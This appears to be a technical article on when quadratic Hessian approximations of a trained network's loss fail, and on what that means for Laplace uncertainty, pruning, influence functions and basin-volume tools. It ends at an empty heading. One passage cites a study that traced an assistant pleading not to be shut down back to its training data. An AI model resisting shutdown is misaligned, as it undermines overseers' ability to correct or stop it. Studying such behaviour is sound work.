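# When Quadratic Approximations of the Loss Landscape Mislead AI Safety Tools

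## The quadratic model of a trained network and the safety tools that use it

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Researchers often picture this as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location, the loss is the height there, and training moves downhill.

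People who work on AI safety want to know things about a trained network that they can't learn from its loss alone: how far to trust its stated confidence, which weights can be removed without harm, which training documents led to a worrying answer, and why training ended at this solution when many others fit the data equally well. Exact answers take too much computation. Measuring the effect of one document would require retraining the whole model without it. *The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of ways to choose which weights to delete from a language model with 125 million weights at about $10^{37628749}$. The usual methods therefore replace the true landscape near the trained weights with a quadratic function, the simplest curved surface, for which the answers are short formulas.

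### From the loss to a quadratic

Here $\theta$ is the list of a model's $n$ weights and $L(\theta)$ is the loss, usually an average over the training examples. In a language model, each example contributes its cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The *gradient* $g$ is the list of the loss's $n$ slopes, one per weight. The *Hessian* $H$ holds the second derivatives. Its entry $h_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. The Hessian has $n^2$ entries, which was already a problem at the end of the 1980s, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, counted about 6.5 million of them for a digit recogniser with 2,600 weights. A model with a billion weights would need $10^{18}$.

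Because $H$ is symmetric, it has $n$ perpendicular *eigenvectors*, which are directions in weight space. The *eigenvalue* $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss along the $i$-th eigenvector, so the loss curves upward along that direction if $\lambda_i$ is positive and downward if it is negative. A direction with an eigenvalue close to zero is a *flat direction*, and a Hessian with an eigenvalue of exactly zero is *degenerate*, meaning it has no inverse.

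Now start at the trained weights $\theta^*$ and take a step $\delta$ away from them. Taylor's theorem gives the loss at the new point:

$$L(\theta^*+\delta) = L(\theta^*) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{terms of third and higher order}.$$

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves the *quadratic model*. Its appeal is clearest when one measures the step along the eigenvectors. If $x_i$ is the distance moved along eigenvector $i$ and $g_i$ the slope in that direction, then

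$$L(\theta^*+\delta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i x_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i x_i^2\right).$$

In the quadratic model, the loss along each eigenvector of the Hessian is a parabola, independent of the others. A minimisation or an integral over a billion dimensions therefore splits into a billion one-dimensional problems, each of which can be solved by hand.

### Three conditions

The quadratic surface is a bowl that can approximate the loss only if the gradient at $\theta^*$ is zero, the curvature is positive in every direction relevant to the question, and the change being studied is small.

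At a *stationary point*, the gradient is zero and the linear term $g^\top\delta$ disappears. Le Cun and colleagues called dropping this term the "extremal" approximation and justified it by deleting weights only after training had converged. Assuming a zero gradient is still routine. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (November 2026), which proposes a method for combining language models, sets the gradient to roughly zero on the grounds that the starting model is "well-converged", but gives no measurement of the gradient at that step of the derivation. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues start with the same assumption, but they warn that the term may not vanish in practice and add an optional correction for it.

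A *non-converged model* is one whose training ended before it reached a stationary point, so some gradient remains. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) noted that training stops where the gradient is small but not zero. Along one eigenvector, the linear term $g_i x_i$ and the quadratic term $\tfrac12\lambda_i x_i^2$ are equal in size at a distance of $2|g_i|/\lambda_i$, and the linear term is larger for any shorter step. Where curvature is strong, that distance is tiny and the linear term can be ignored. Along a flat direction the distance is very large, so a gradient that looks negligible overall can still outweigh the curvature there.

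The quadratic has a single minimum only if its curvature is positive in every direction. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the quadratic falls without limit in that direction. A zero eigenvalue replaces the single minimum with a line of equally good points. Some questions require positive curvature only in the directions that matter, because they don't involve every direction. For example, if a step has no component along a flat direction, the curvature there doesn't affect the change in loss. Most of the tools below, however, use the inverse or determinant of the whole Hessian, which depends on the curvature in every direction.

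The small-step condition keeps the dropped terms small. Third-order terms grow with the cube of the distance, so they eventually overtake the quadratic term, at a distance that depends on the network. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) puts this distance at 1 in weight space. That is at best a rule of thumb, because one can often rescale a network's weights, and therefore distances in weight space, without changing what the network computes.

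### A network with two weights

All of this is visible in a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input by both. Give it one training example with input 1 and target 1. The output is $ab$ and the loss is

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2.$$

The two slopes are $(ab-1)b$ and $(ab-1)a$, so every point with $ab=1$ is a stationary point, and the loss there is zero. The Hessian is

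$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1 \\ 2ab-1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{which at } a=b=1 \text{ becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $a=b=1$, the Hessian has eigenvalue 2 in the direction $(1,1)$, where both weights grow together, and eigenvalue 0 in the direction $(1,-1)$, where one grows as the other shrinks. The quadratic model around this point is $\tfrac12(\delta_a+\delta_b)^2$.

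Take a step $(t,-t)$ along the flat direction. The output becomes $(1+t)(1-t) = 1-t^2$, and the loss rises to $t^4/2$. The quadratic model puts the rise at zero for every $t$, however large. For a small step that hardly matters, because $t^4$ is minute. For a large one it does:

| Step from (1, 1) | New weights | Output | Actual loss | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
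| (1, 1) | 2, 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 2, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, −0.5) | 2, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

The step in the bottom row lands on the curve $ab=1$, along which the loss is zero. The quadratic model instead predicts zero loss along the straight line $a+b=2$, which touches the curve only at the starting point. Away from that point, the model therefore underestimates the loss along the line and overestimates it along the curve.

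In this example, the positive curvature condition fails even though the gradient is exactly zero and the loss could not be lower.

### Four formulas from one expansion

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data, and people turn to the *Laplace approximation* to find out when a confident answer deserves trust. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe it, the trained weights are just one plausible setting among many, and the plausibility of any setting is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)}$. (Here $L$ is the sum of the losses, not their average, plus any penalty on large weights.) Put the quadratic model into the exponent, with the gradient term gone, and the result is a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$ with covariance

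$$\Sigma = H^{-1}.$$

The variance along eigenvector $i$ is $1/\lambda_i$, so it is larger in directions where the loss curves less. A user can draw several sets of weights from this Gaussian and compare their predictions on a new input. If the predictions differ widely, the network's confidence on that input is unreliable. The method needs no change to training, so a user can apply it to a downloaded network.

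Pruning, the deletion of weights, serves to save memory and money. The safety question is whether the smaller copy that goes into use still behaves like the model that passed the tests. Deleting weight $k$ means taking a step of exactly $-\theta_k$ along one axis, and the quadratic model gives the cost of that step, the weight's *saliency*:

$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,\theta_k^2.$$

Le Cun and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest saliency, retrained and repeated. They estimated the effect of removing many weights by adding up their saliencies, which ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. For their digit recogniser, the estimate matched the measured loss until about 800 of the 2,578 weights had been deleted. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected that the off-diagonal entries were large in every problem they had looked at. Their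 method adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deleted one, which requires $H^{-1}$. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues connect pruning to the Laplace approximation by pointing out that the pruned weight vector with the lowest loss under the quadratic model is also the most probable one under the Laplace Gaussian.

When an assistant pleads not to be shut down, is it repeating a passage from its training data, or drawing on something more general? Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked which training examples contribute most to such a behaviour, in models with up to 52 billion parameters. An *influence function* estimates how the model would change if one example $z$ counted a little more. Raising its weight by $\epsilon$ adds a slope of $\epsilon\nabla L_z$ to the bottom of the bowl, where $L_z$ is the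 loss on that example alone. The bottom moves to the point where the two forces balance, $H\delta + \epsilon\nabla L_z = 0$, which gives $\delta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L_z$. Let $f$ be whatever one wants to explain, say the log-probability of the plea. Its change per unit of $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_z.$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, corresponds to adding one more copy of $z$, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ to removing it. This is convenient because one computes $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ only once, and multiplying it by the gradient of each candidate example then takes little compute.

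*Basin volume* enters an argument about what training tends to produce. Many settings of the weights can fit the same data and still behave differently elsewhere, so it matters for safety which of them training is likely to find. According to the volume hypothesis, which Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, set out in several versions, the solutions that fill more of weight space are the likelier ones. To estimate that size from the quadratic model, pick a tolerance $T$ and ask how far one can go before the loss has risen by $T$. Along eigenvector $i$ the answer is $\sqrt{2T/\lambda_i}$. These distances are the radii of an ellipsoid, with volume

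$$V = V_n\,\frac{(2T)^{n/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}},$$

where $V_n$ is the volume of the unit ball in $n$ dimensions and $\det H$ is the product of all the eigenvalues. Since one eigenvalue of zero makes the volume infinite, practical versions have to treat the small ones specially. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) multiplied only the largest eigenvalues together and took the logarithm of that product as a measure of inverse volume. Scherlis and Belrose note that volume shrinks in proportion to $T^{n/2}$ whenever the Hessian has full rank, meaning no zero eigenvalues. A degenerate Hessian calls for a different exponent, the *local learning coefficient*.

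All of these formulas except the simple saliency divide by the eigenvalues, so the flattest directions can contribute most to the result. In those directions, a leftover gradient also causes the most error, and the loss may vary only through higher-order terms, as in the two-weight network. At $a=b=1$ in that network, $H$ has no inverse, so the Laplace approximation and the influence function, which both need $H^{-1}$, are undefined, and the formula for basin volume divides by zero.

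### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

Large networks do not avoid this problem. Hassibi and Stork wrote in the early 1990s that the Hessian is normally degenerate, and *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) describes modern networks as typically "neither optimal nor stationary", which leaves the influence formula undefined as it stands. In practice, people usually change the Hessian in two ways before inverting it.

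*Damping* means adding a small positive constant to every eigenvalue. With a constant of 0.01, an eigenvalue of 0 becomes 0.01, and its inverse is 100 instead of infinity. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain that this has the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared distance from the trained weights. Hassibi and Stork saw this as a benefit, since discouraging long steps also makes it safer to ignore the higher-order terms. They used constants between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$ and reported that their pruning method was insensitive to the choice. Not every quantity can be. In the two-weight network, the Laplace variance along the flat direction is one divided by the constant, regardless of the data, so going from one end of their range to the other changes it by a factor of ten thousand.

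Damping by a small constant does not make strongly negative eigenvalues positive, so people replace the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, the curvature that the loss would have if the network's outputs changed linearly with the weights. For common losses such as cross-entropy, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but it can still have zeros, so people usually add damping as well. Suppose that training of the two-weight network had stopped slightly off the curve, at $a=b=1.1$. The true Hessian there has an eigenvalue of −0.21 in the direction $(1,-1)$. The Gauss-Newton matrix has an eigenvalue of 0 in that direction, which damping makes positive.

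The repaired formula always returns a number, but it no longer measures quite the same thing as the original. Dixon and colleagues read the damped inverse as a filter that reduces the contribution of any direction in which a small change in the weights would strongly alter the model's predictions. When the damping constant is very large, the filter disappears and influence depends only on how similar two gradients are.

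In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how well a quadratic of this kind follows a real language model. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and saved it after every tenth of the run. From each saved point, they continued training on a local quadratic, built with the Gauss-Newton matrix, instead of the true loss. They then checked how long the predicted fall in loss stayed within 10 percent of the real one. From points in the first half of the run, it did so for at most 1.9 percent of the training budget. From the point at 90 percent, it did so for between 8.4 and 10 percent, and 10 percent was the longest stretch they tried. This supports the small-step condition late in training, at least for a model of this size. It does not support setting the gradient to zero, because their quadratic kept the gradient term.

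## Checking whether training stopped at a minimum

The Laplace approximation, saliency, influence functions and the basin volume formula all leave out the gradient term. A user can check whether leaving it out is justified for a particular model, but the curves that training software plots by default aren't enough to determine this.

### Measuring the gradient

The number to look at is the *full-batch gradient norm*, the length of the gradient of the loss averaged over the whole training set. Training itself rarely computes it. Each step of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) and its relatives uses the gradient on a *minibatch*, a small random sample of examples, and that gradient is the true one plus noise. If $\hat g$ is the gradient on $m$ randomly drawn examples, its average squared length is

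$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2 = \|g\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. The noise term is usually positive even at an exact minimum, so the norm in a training log can stay high whether or not training reached one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, ran into this with ResNet-101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. A few hundred images gave a gradient norm of 2.68. As they enlarged the sample the figure sank, and it levelled off at 0.70 with about 160,000 images.

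Another method removes the noise without such large samples. The inner product of the gradients on two independent minibatches equals $\|g\|^2$ on average, because their noise terms are independent, so averaging over many pairs gives a usable estimate. With either method, the gradient must be that of the loss in the tool's formula, including any penalty on large weights.

No fixed threshold separates a small gradient norm from a large one. For example, the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ has a gradient norm of 0.33 at $a=b=1.1$. At $a=11$, $b=0.11$, the output and the loss are the same, but the norm is 2.31.

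### The further fall that the quadratic predicts

The quadratic model supplies a better yardstick. If all eigenvalues are positive, the bottom of the bowl lies at $\delta=-H^{-1}g$, and the loss there is lower than at the trained weights by

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g = \sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{2\lambda_i}.$$

In the two-weight network, with the Gauss-Newton matrix and very light damping, $\Delta$ is 0.022 at both settings. This correctly equals the entire loss, since the loss can fall to zero.

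$\Delta$ also limits the error from ignoring the gradient. If a tool predicts that a step $\delta$ will raise the loss by $q=\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the magnitude of the omitted linear term to at most $2\sqrt{\Delta q}$. This bound guarantees that the term is below 10 percent of the prediction only if $\Delta$ is less than $q/400$. That is the worst case, and the term will be smaller for most steps. When the step is known in advance, the term can be computed directly. For the deletion of weight $k$ it is $-g_k\theta_k$, which takes almost no extra computation once the gradient is available.

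Flat and negatively curved directions cause the same problems for $\Delta$ as for the other formulas that invert the Hessian, so it makes sense to compute $\Delta$ with several damping constants. A model that fails the check can still be analyzed with methods that don't require a stationary point, such as some variants of the Laplace approximation and, for influence functions, the proximal Bregman response function.

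### Why a level loss curve is not enough

Most people judge that training has finished when the loss stops falling. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with the standard schedule, which divides the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs (passes through the data). Within each stage, the loss levelled off while the gradient norm stayed roughly constant. To check whether training had been too short, they then held the learning rate at 0.01 for 300 epochs. The loss did not clearly improve after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm still did not approach zero.

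A short calculation shows how both can be true. In the quadratic model, a step of size $\eta$ along the minibatch gradient changes the loss on average by

$$-\eta\,\|g\|^2 + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g^\top H \hat g\big].$$

The first term is the decrease in loss from moving downhill, and the second is the increase from bouncing against the steep sides of the valley. When they cancel, the loss stays level even though $\|g\|$ is well above zero. Halving the step size halves the first term and quarters the second, so the loss starts to fall again.

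The user can therefore test whether training stopped at a minimum, with little compute, by continuing training for a while with a smaller step size and seeing whether the loss drops. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the distribution of the weights has settled but the gradient has not vanished, switching to a sufficiently small step size lowers the expected loss. Their proof covers only the first step after the change, because curvature may increase later.

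The usual training curve adds to the confusion because it averages the loss over all the weights the network passed through during an epoch. When Zhang and colleagues instead computed the loss on the whole training set using the weights at the end of each epoch, the curve was much more jagged.

Checking whether the weights have stopped moving doesn't help either. Many learning rate schedules reduce the step size almost to zero by the end of the run, so the weights stop moving even if the gradient is not close to zero.

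### Networks with no minimum to reach

For many modern networks the penalised loss has no stationary point at all. The reason is *normalisation layers*, which rescale a layer's signals to a standard size. If such a layer follows a group of weights $\zeta$, then multiplying $\zeta$ by any positive number $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Write $f$ for the loss on the data alone, so that $f(c\zeta)=f(\zeta)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives

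$$\zeta^\top\nabla f(\zeta) = 0.$$

The data gradient is at right angles to the weights. Now add *weight decay*, in the form of a penalty $\gamma\|\zeta\|^2$ that discourages large weights. Its gradient is $2\gamma\zeta$, which points along the weights. Two perpendicular vectors can't cancel, and by Pythagoras

$$\|\nabla f + 2\gamma\zeta\|^2 = \|\nabla f\|^2 + 4\gamma^2\|\zeta\|^2,$$

which is positive unless $\zeta=0$. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, give this proof and note that it applies to ResNets and to Transformers, the architecture behind language models. Intuitively, one can always shrink $\zeta$ a little more, which lowers the penalty and costs nothing in accuracy.

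The quadratic model fails badly here. Suppose the data gradient is exactly zero. The data loss is then flat along $\zeta$, so the penalty provides all of the slope, $2\gamma\|\zeta\|$, and all of the curvature, $2\gamma$. Dividing the slope by the curvature puts the model's minimum at a distance of $\|\zeta\|$, at $\zeta=0$, where the normalisation layer would divide zero by zero. In practice, programmers prevent this by adding a small constant to the denominator. Stationary points can then exist, but Ahn and colleagues point out that they lie where the signal is about as small as that constant, and that the curvature there is very large.

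How much this matters depends on the tool. If the tool's formula uses only the data loss, the penalty's slope is irrelevant, and the data gradient may still be zero. If the tool uses a Laplace approximation that includes the penalty, the problem remains for these weights.

The same right angle determines what happens to the gradient norm late in training. Each gradient step is perpendicular to $\zeta$ and so makes the weights slightly longer, while weight decay shortens them. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, worked out where the two effects balance for plain SGD. In the notation used here, the ratio of minibatch gradient norm to weight norm settles at

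$$\frac{\|\hat g\|}{\|\zeta\|} = 2\sqrt{\gamma/\eta}.$$

The step size is usually lowered towards the end of training, which raises the ratio because the step size is in the denominator. Cutting the step size to a tenth multiplies the ratio's equilibrium value by about 3.2. The actual ratio lags behind this value because smaller steps also slow the approach to equilibrium.

### The edge of stability

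Networks without normalisation or weight decay can also fail to settle because the step size is too large for the curvature. On a parabola $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$ with curvature $\lambda$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ takes $x$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)x$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the multiplier is below −1, so each step crosses the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. For a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200. With a curvature of 190, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.9 and the oscillation dies out. With a curvature of 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 100 steps the distance from the minimum has grown almost 14,000-fold.

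Training can succeed even when the *sharpness*, here the largest Hessian eigenvalue, doesn't stay below the threshold, contrary to what the quadratic suggests. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained a small network on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using the full-batch gradient to avoid minibatch noise. At a step size of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200. The weights began to oscillate with growing swings, as the quadratic predicts, and the loss spiked. Then the swings stopped growing. For the rest of the run, the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold, and the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over time. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, raising the threshold to 300, the sharpness immediately started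 to rise again.

They saw the same pattern in convolutional networks and a small Transformer, and called it the *edge of stability*. Avoiding it is possible but makes training slow. For one standard image network, training with any step size small enough to stay below the threshold would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at the larger step size they used.

A quadratic can't reproduce this, because its curvature is the same everywhere and nothing can stop the swings once they start to grow. The explanation in *Self-Stabilization* (2022) takes the expansion one order further. Let the weights oscillate around a central point $\bar\theta$, displaced by $x$ along the sharpest eigenvector $u$, and let $S$ be the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is

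$$\nabla L(\bar\theta + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar\theta) + xS\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S.$$

The middle term drives the weights back and forth across the valley. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, so it is zero for any quadratic. A step against it moves the weights towards lower sharpness. The term grows with $x^2$, so it becomes strong only when the swings are large. It then brings the sharpness back below the threshold, the swings shrink, and the cycle begins again.

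Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged this equation over the oscillations. The middle term drops out, leaving a smooth path, the *central flow*, that follows the loss gradient plus a penalty on sharpness. Their derivation was informal, but the flow closely predicted the long-run course of training on several architectures. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived it as a formal limit for valleys with very steep sides.

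The three-term equation shows that the gradient norm of a finished model can be a poor guide to $\Delta$. Suppose the sharpness is 200 and the last step left the weights 0.01 from the centre of the valley. This displacement alone contributes a gradient of 2, which looks alarming, but it adds only $2^2/(2\times200)=0.01$ to $\Delta$. Averaging the weights over the last steps and measuring the gradient at the average removes most of this component. Any slope that remains after averaging is more serious, especially along flat directions.

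The threshold of $2/\eta$ is exact only for full-batch gradient descent. The 2021 experiments showed that with minibatches the sharpness need not settle at any fixed value, though larger step sizes and smaller batches still led to lower sharpness. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) tracked a substitute for sharpness that takes less compute, the change in the gradient between consecutive steps divided by the distance moved. With minibatches and a constant step size, this measure rose and then levelled off in most of the paper's runs, which included two language models. Something similar probably happens in ordinary training, but nobody can yet compute the level in advance.

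### Measurements on real training runs

Tran and colleagues also measured gradient norms through training, using the full training set for images and samples of 100,000 for text. Together with the runs by Zhang and colleagues, their results cover small and large image collections and three kinds of language model:

| Network and data | Measured by | Gradient norm during training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Zhang and colleagues | Fell to about zero |
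| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Tran and colleagues | Fell |
| BERT, web text | Tran and colleagues | Fell with AdamW, the more effective of two optimisers |
| GPT-2, mixed text | Tran and colleagues | Hardly fell |
| Transformer-XL, Wikipedia text | Zhang and colleagues | Did not approach zero |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | Zhang and colleagues | Roughly constant within each stage |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Tran and colleagues | Rose |

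Whether the gradient is close to zero when training stops seems to depend on whether the network can fit its training data almost perfectly. It can on CIFAR-10, and when the cross-entropy on every example approaches zero, the gradient must too, as long as the weights stay bounded. BERT fits this explanation less well, since its training ended before one full pass through the dataset.

The rising gradient norm on ImageNet may be weaker evidence that training was moving away from stationary points than Tran and colleagues suggest. If the scale of some weights doesn't affect the output, halving them doubles their gradient without changing any predictions, so a rising norm can simply mean that the weights are shrinking. Defazio provides good evidence for this in a language model with 120 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens. Its gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of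 the run, while the weight norm fell rapidly. When he reduced the weight decay in step with the learning rate, most of the rise disappeared and the final loss was lower. The effect doesn't appear with only 10 billion tokens, which may be why it often goes unnoticed in optimiser tests.

Later work on language-model training supports this. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the norm rose sharply late in training with a weight decay of 0.5, and that holding the learning rate constant for most of the run led to lower final norms than decreasing it throughout. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the norm more than doubled at a weight decay of 0.05 and was steadier at 0.002. A user who compares two checkpoints should therefore compare $\Delta$, or at least check the weight norms as well.

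Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained a network with about 820,000 weights to read handwritten digits and recorded its weights for 200 epochs. Every run reached zero training error by epoch 100, but the weights kept moving long distances afterwards. He concluded that they were crossing a large flat basin and had not reached a critical point. However, he measured distances, not gradients, and the loss can keep falling after every training digit is classified correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence for flat directions than for a large remaining gradient.

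The clearest recent case of a model whose training stopped before reaching a minimum is OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained it on 400 billion tokens, which is 0.89 of a pass through their data, so no document was repeated. Its loss on held-out text was still falling when the budget ran out, from 2.59 at 350 billion tokens to 2.58 at the end. The power law they fitted to the curve implies that another doubling of the data would lower the loss by about 3 percent, and they could not identify a floor. In a single pass, held-out text is a fair substitute for training text, so the falling loss is good evidence that the average gradient had not vanished.

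Not all of OPEN-1B's weights had settled either. The norms of the query and key matrices, which determine where the model directs its attention, stopped growing after roughly 120 to 180 billion tokens, but those of the value matrices grew until the end of training. The median gradient norm was 0.13, but it was calculated from minibatches over the whole run, so it doesn't measure how close the final weights are to a stationary point. Anyone with enough computing power can measure the full gradient, because Donaghy and colleagues released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

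### Models trained in several stages

A chat assistant is usually pretrained on a large body of text, then trained in one or more further rounds on smaller and more selective data. Even if the last round converges perfectly, the final weights minimise only that round's loss.

Suppose the first training stage teaches the two-weight network to output 1 and the second teaches it to output 2. Training ends at $a=b=\sqrt2$, where the second loss and its gradient are both zero, but the first loss is 0.5 and its gradient has norm 2. This point doesn't minimize the sum of the two losses either, because the sum is lowest at an output of 1.5.

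When someone asks which pretraining documents made an assistant behave in a certain way, the influence formula assumes that the weights minimize the loss on those documents, but further training has moved them away from that minimum. To check for this, one should measure the gradient on each training stage's data separately. SOURCE, a method for tracing behaviour to training data, accounts for the multiple stages by splitting training into segments.

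### Where the gradient nearly vanishes

Among whole networks, those trained on small classification tasks come closest to a minimum, as the CIFAR-10 runs show. $\Delta$, the largest further drop in loss that the quadratic predicts, is also small for these tasks. For a two-class prediction that gives the correct answer probability $p$, the loss has slope $-(1-p)$ and curvature $p(1-p)$ with respect to the network's output, so $\Delta=(1-p)/(2p)$. When $p$ is near 1, this is about half of the remaining loss. If the loss is 0.001, the quadratic predicts that it can fall by at most about another 0.0005.

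Weight decay can create a minimum where there was none if the scale of the weights affects the output. For example, a single weight $w$ might have loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$, which is the cross-entropy for one example that the model can classify correctly. This loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, so it has no minimum. Adding a penalty of $0.01w^2$ creates one at $w\approx2.8$, and gradient descent with a moderate step size will reach it if it runs long enough. Weight decay has the opposite effect on weights that a normalisation layer rescales, where it prevents a stationary point.

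The last layer of a network is the most dependable case. When all the earlier layers are frozen, the output is a linear function of the remaining weights, so cross-entropy plus a penalty $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ has exactly one minimum. The Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, and its eigenvalues are all at least $2\gamma$. A standard solver can reduce the gradient to rounding error in a problem of this size, even if the network as a whole stopped training early. The user still has to run the solver, because the last layer of a non-converged model may not be at its own minimum either.

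## Measuring curvature and flat directions

Positive curvature is not guaranteed outside the last layer of a network, so one has to measure the curvature. The Hessian of a large model is too big to store, but one can still multiply it by vectors, and a modest number of these products is enough to estimate how many directions are steep, nearly flat or curved downward.

### Hessian-vector products

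For a unit vector $v$ in weight space, the product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$. Two gradients, computed a short distance $\varepsilon$ to either side of the trained weights, are enough to estimate it:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta^*+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta^*-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The inner product of $Hv$ with $v$ is the curvature along $v$. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) used this formula on language models split across many GPUs, where computing each $Hv$ takes about as long as two gradient computations. Automatic differentiation, the technique used to compute gradients, can also produce $Hv$ without choosing $\varepsilon$.

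If $\varepsilon$ is too large, higher-order terms of the loss distort the estimate. In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the formula gives a curvature of $\varepsilon^2/2$ along the flat direction at $a=b=1$, where the true curvature is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the two gradients are almost equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. On a model with 160 million parameters, Granziol and Juarev found clear large eigenvalues for $\varepsilon$ between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Their general estimate for 32-bit arithmetic allows $\varepsilon$ up to 0.01, so trying several values is safer than relying on that estimate.

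### Estimating the spectrum with the Lanczos method

The *Lanczos method* turns $m$ of these products into an estimate of the whole distribution of eigenvalues. It starts from a random unit vector $q_1$. Each step multiplies the latest vector by $H$, subtracts the components along all the vectors so far, and scales the remainder to length 1 to get the next vector. The inner products and lengths from these steps form a small $m\times m$ matrix $T$, with nonzero entries only on and next to the diagonal. Each eigenvalue of $T$ approximates a group of eigenvalues of $H$. The estimated size of the group is the number of weights, $n$, times the square of the first entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector of $T$.

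For the two-weight network at $a=b=1$, the starting vector $q_1=(1,0)$ gives $Hq_1=(1,1)$, and subtracting the component along $q_1$ leaves $q_2=(0,1)$. All four entries of the matrix $T$ are 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the squared first entry of each unit eigenvector is ½. Multiplying ½ by $n=2$ gives a count of one for each eigenvalue, which is exact because $m=n$.

In a large network $m$ is far smaller than $n$, which limits how small an eigenvalue one can detect. Meterez and colleagues give the rule of thumb that $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest. With 10 steps the limit is a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, and with the 1,200 steps they used it is about 1/1,400,000. An estimate of zero therefore only means that the eigenvalue is below this limit. This is a serious problem for any tool that divides by eigenvalues, because the method can't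 distinguish $10^{-7}$ from $10^{-10}$, but their inverses differ by a factor of a thousand.

Runs with many steps need a lot of memory. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular to each other, which can produce spurious copies of large eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy after about 100 steps unless they stored every vector and repeatedly corrected the angles. For a model with 168 million total weights, this took about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 GPUs.

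The amount of data seems to matter less. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between spectra from 10 million and 100 million tokens, and Granziol and Juarev got nearly the same spectrum after enlarging their sample 30-fold. *WinQ* (2026), which uses the method to study language models with low-precision weights, used only 200,000 tokens.

### What the spectra look like

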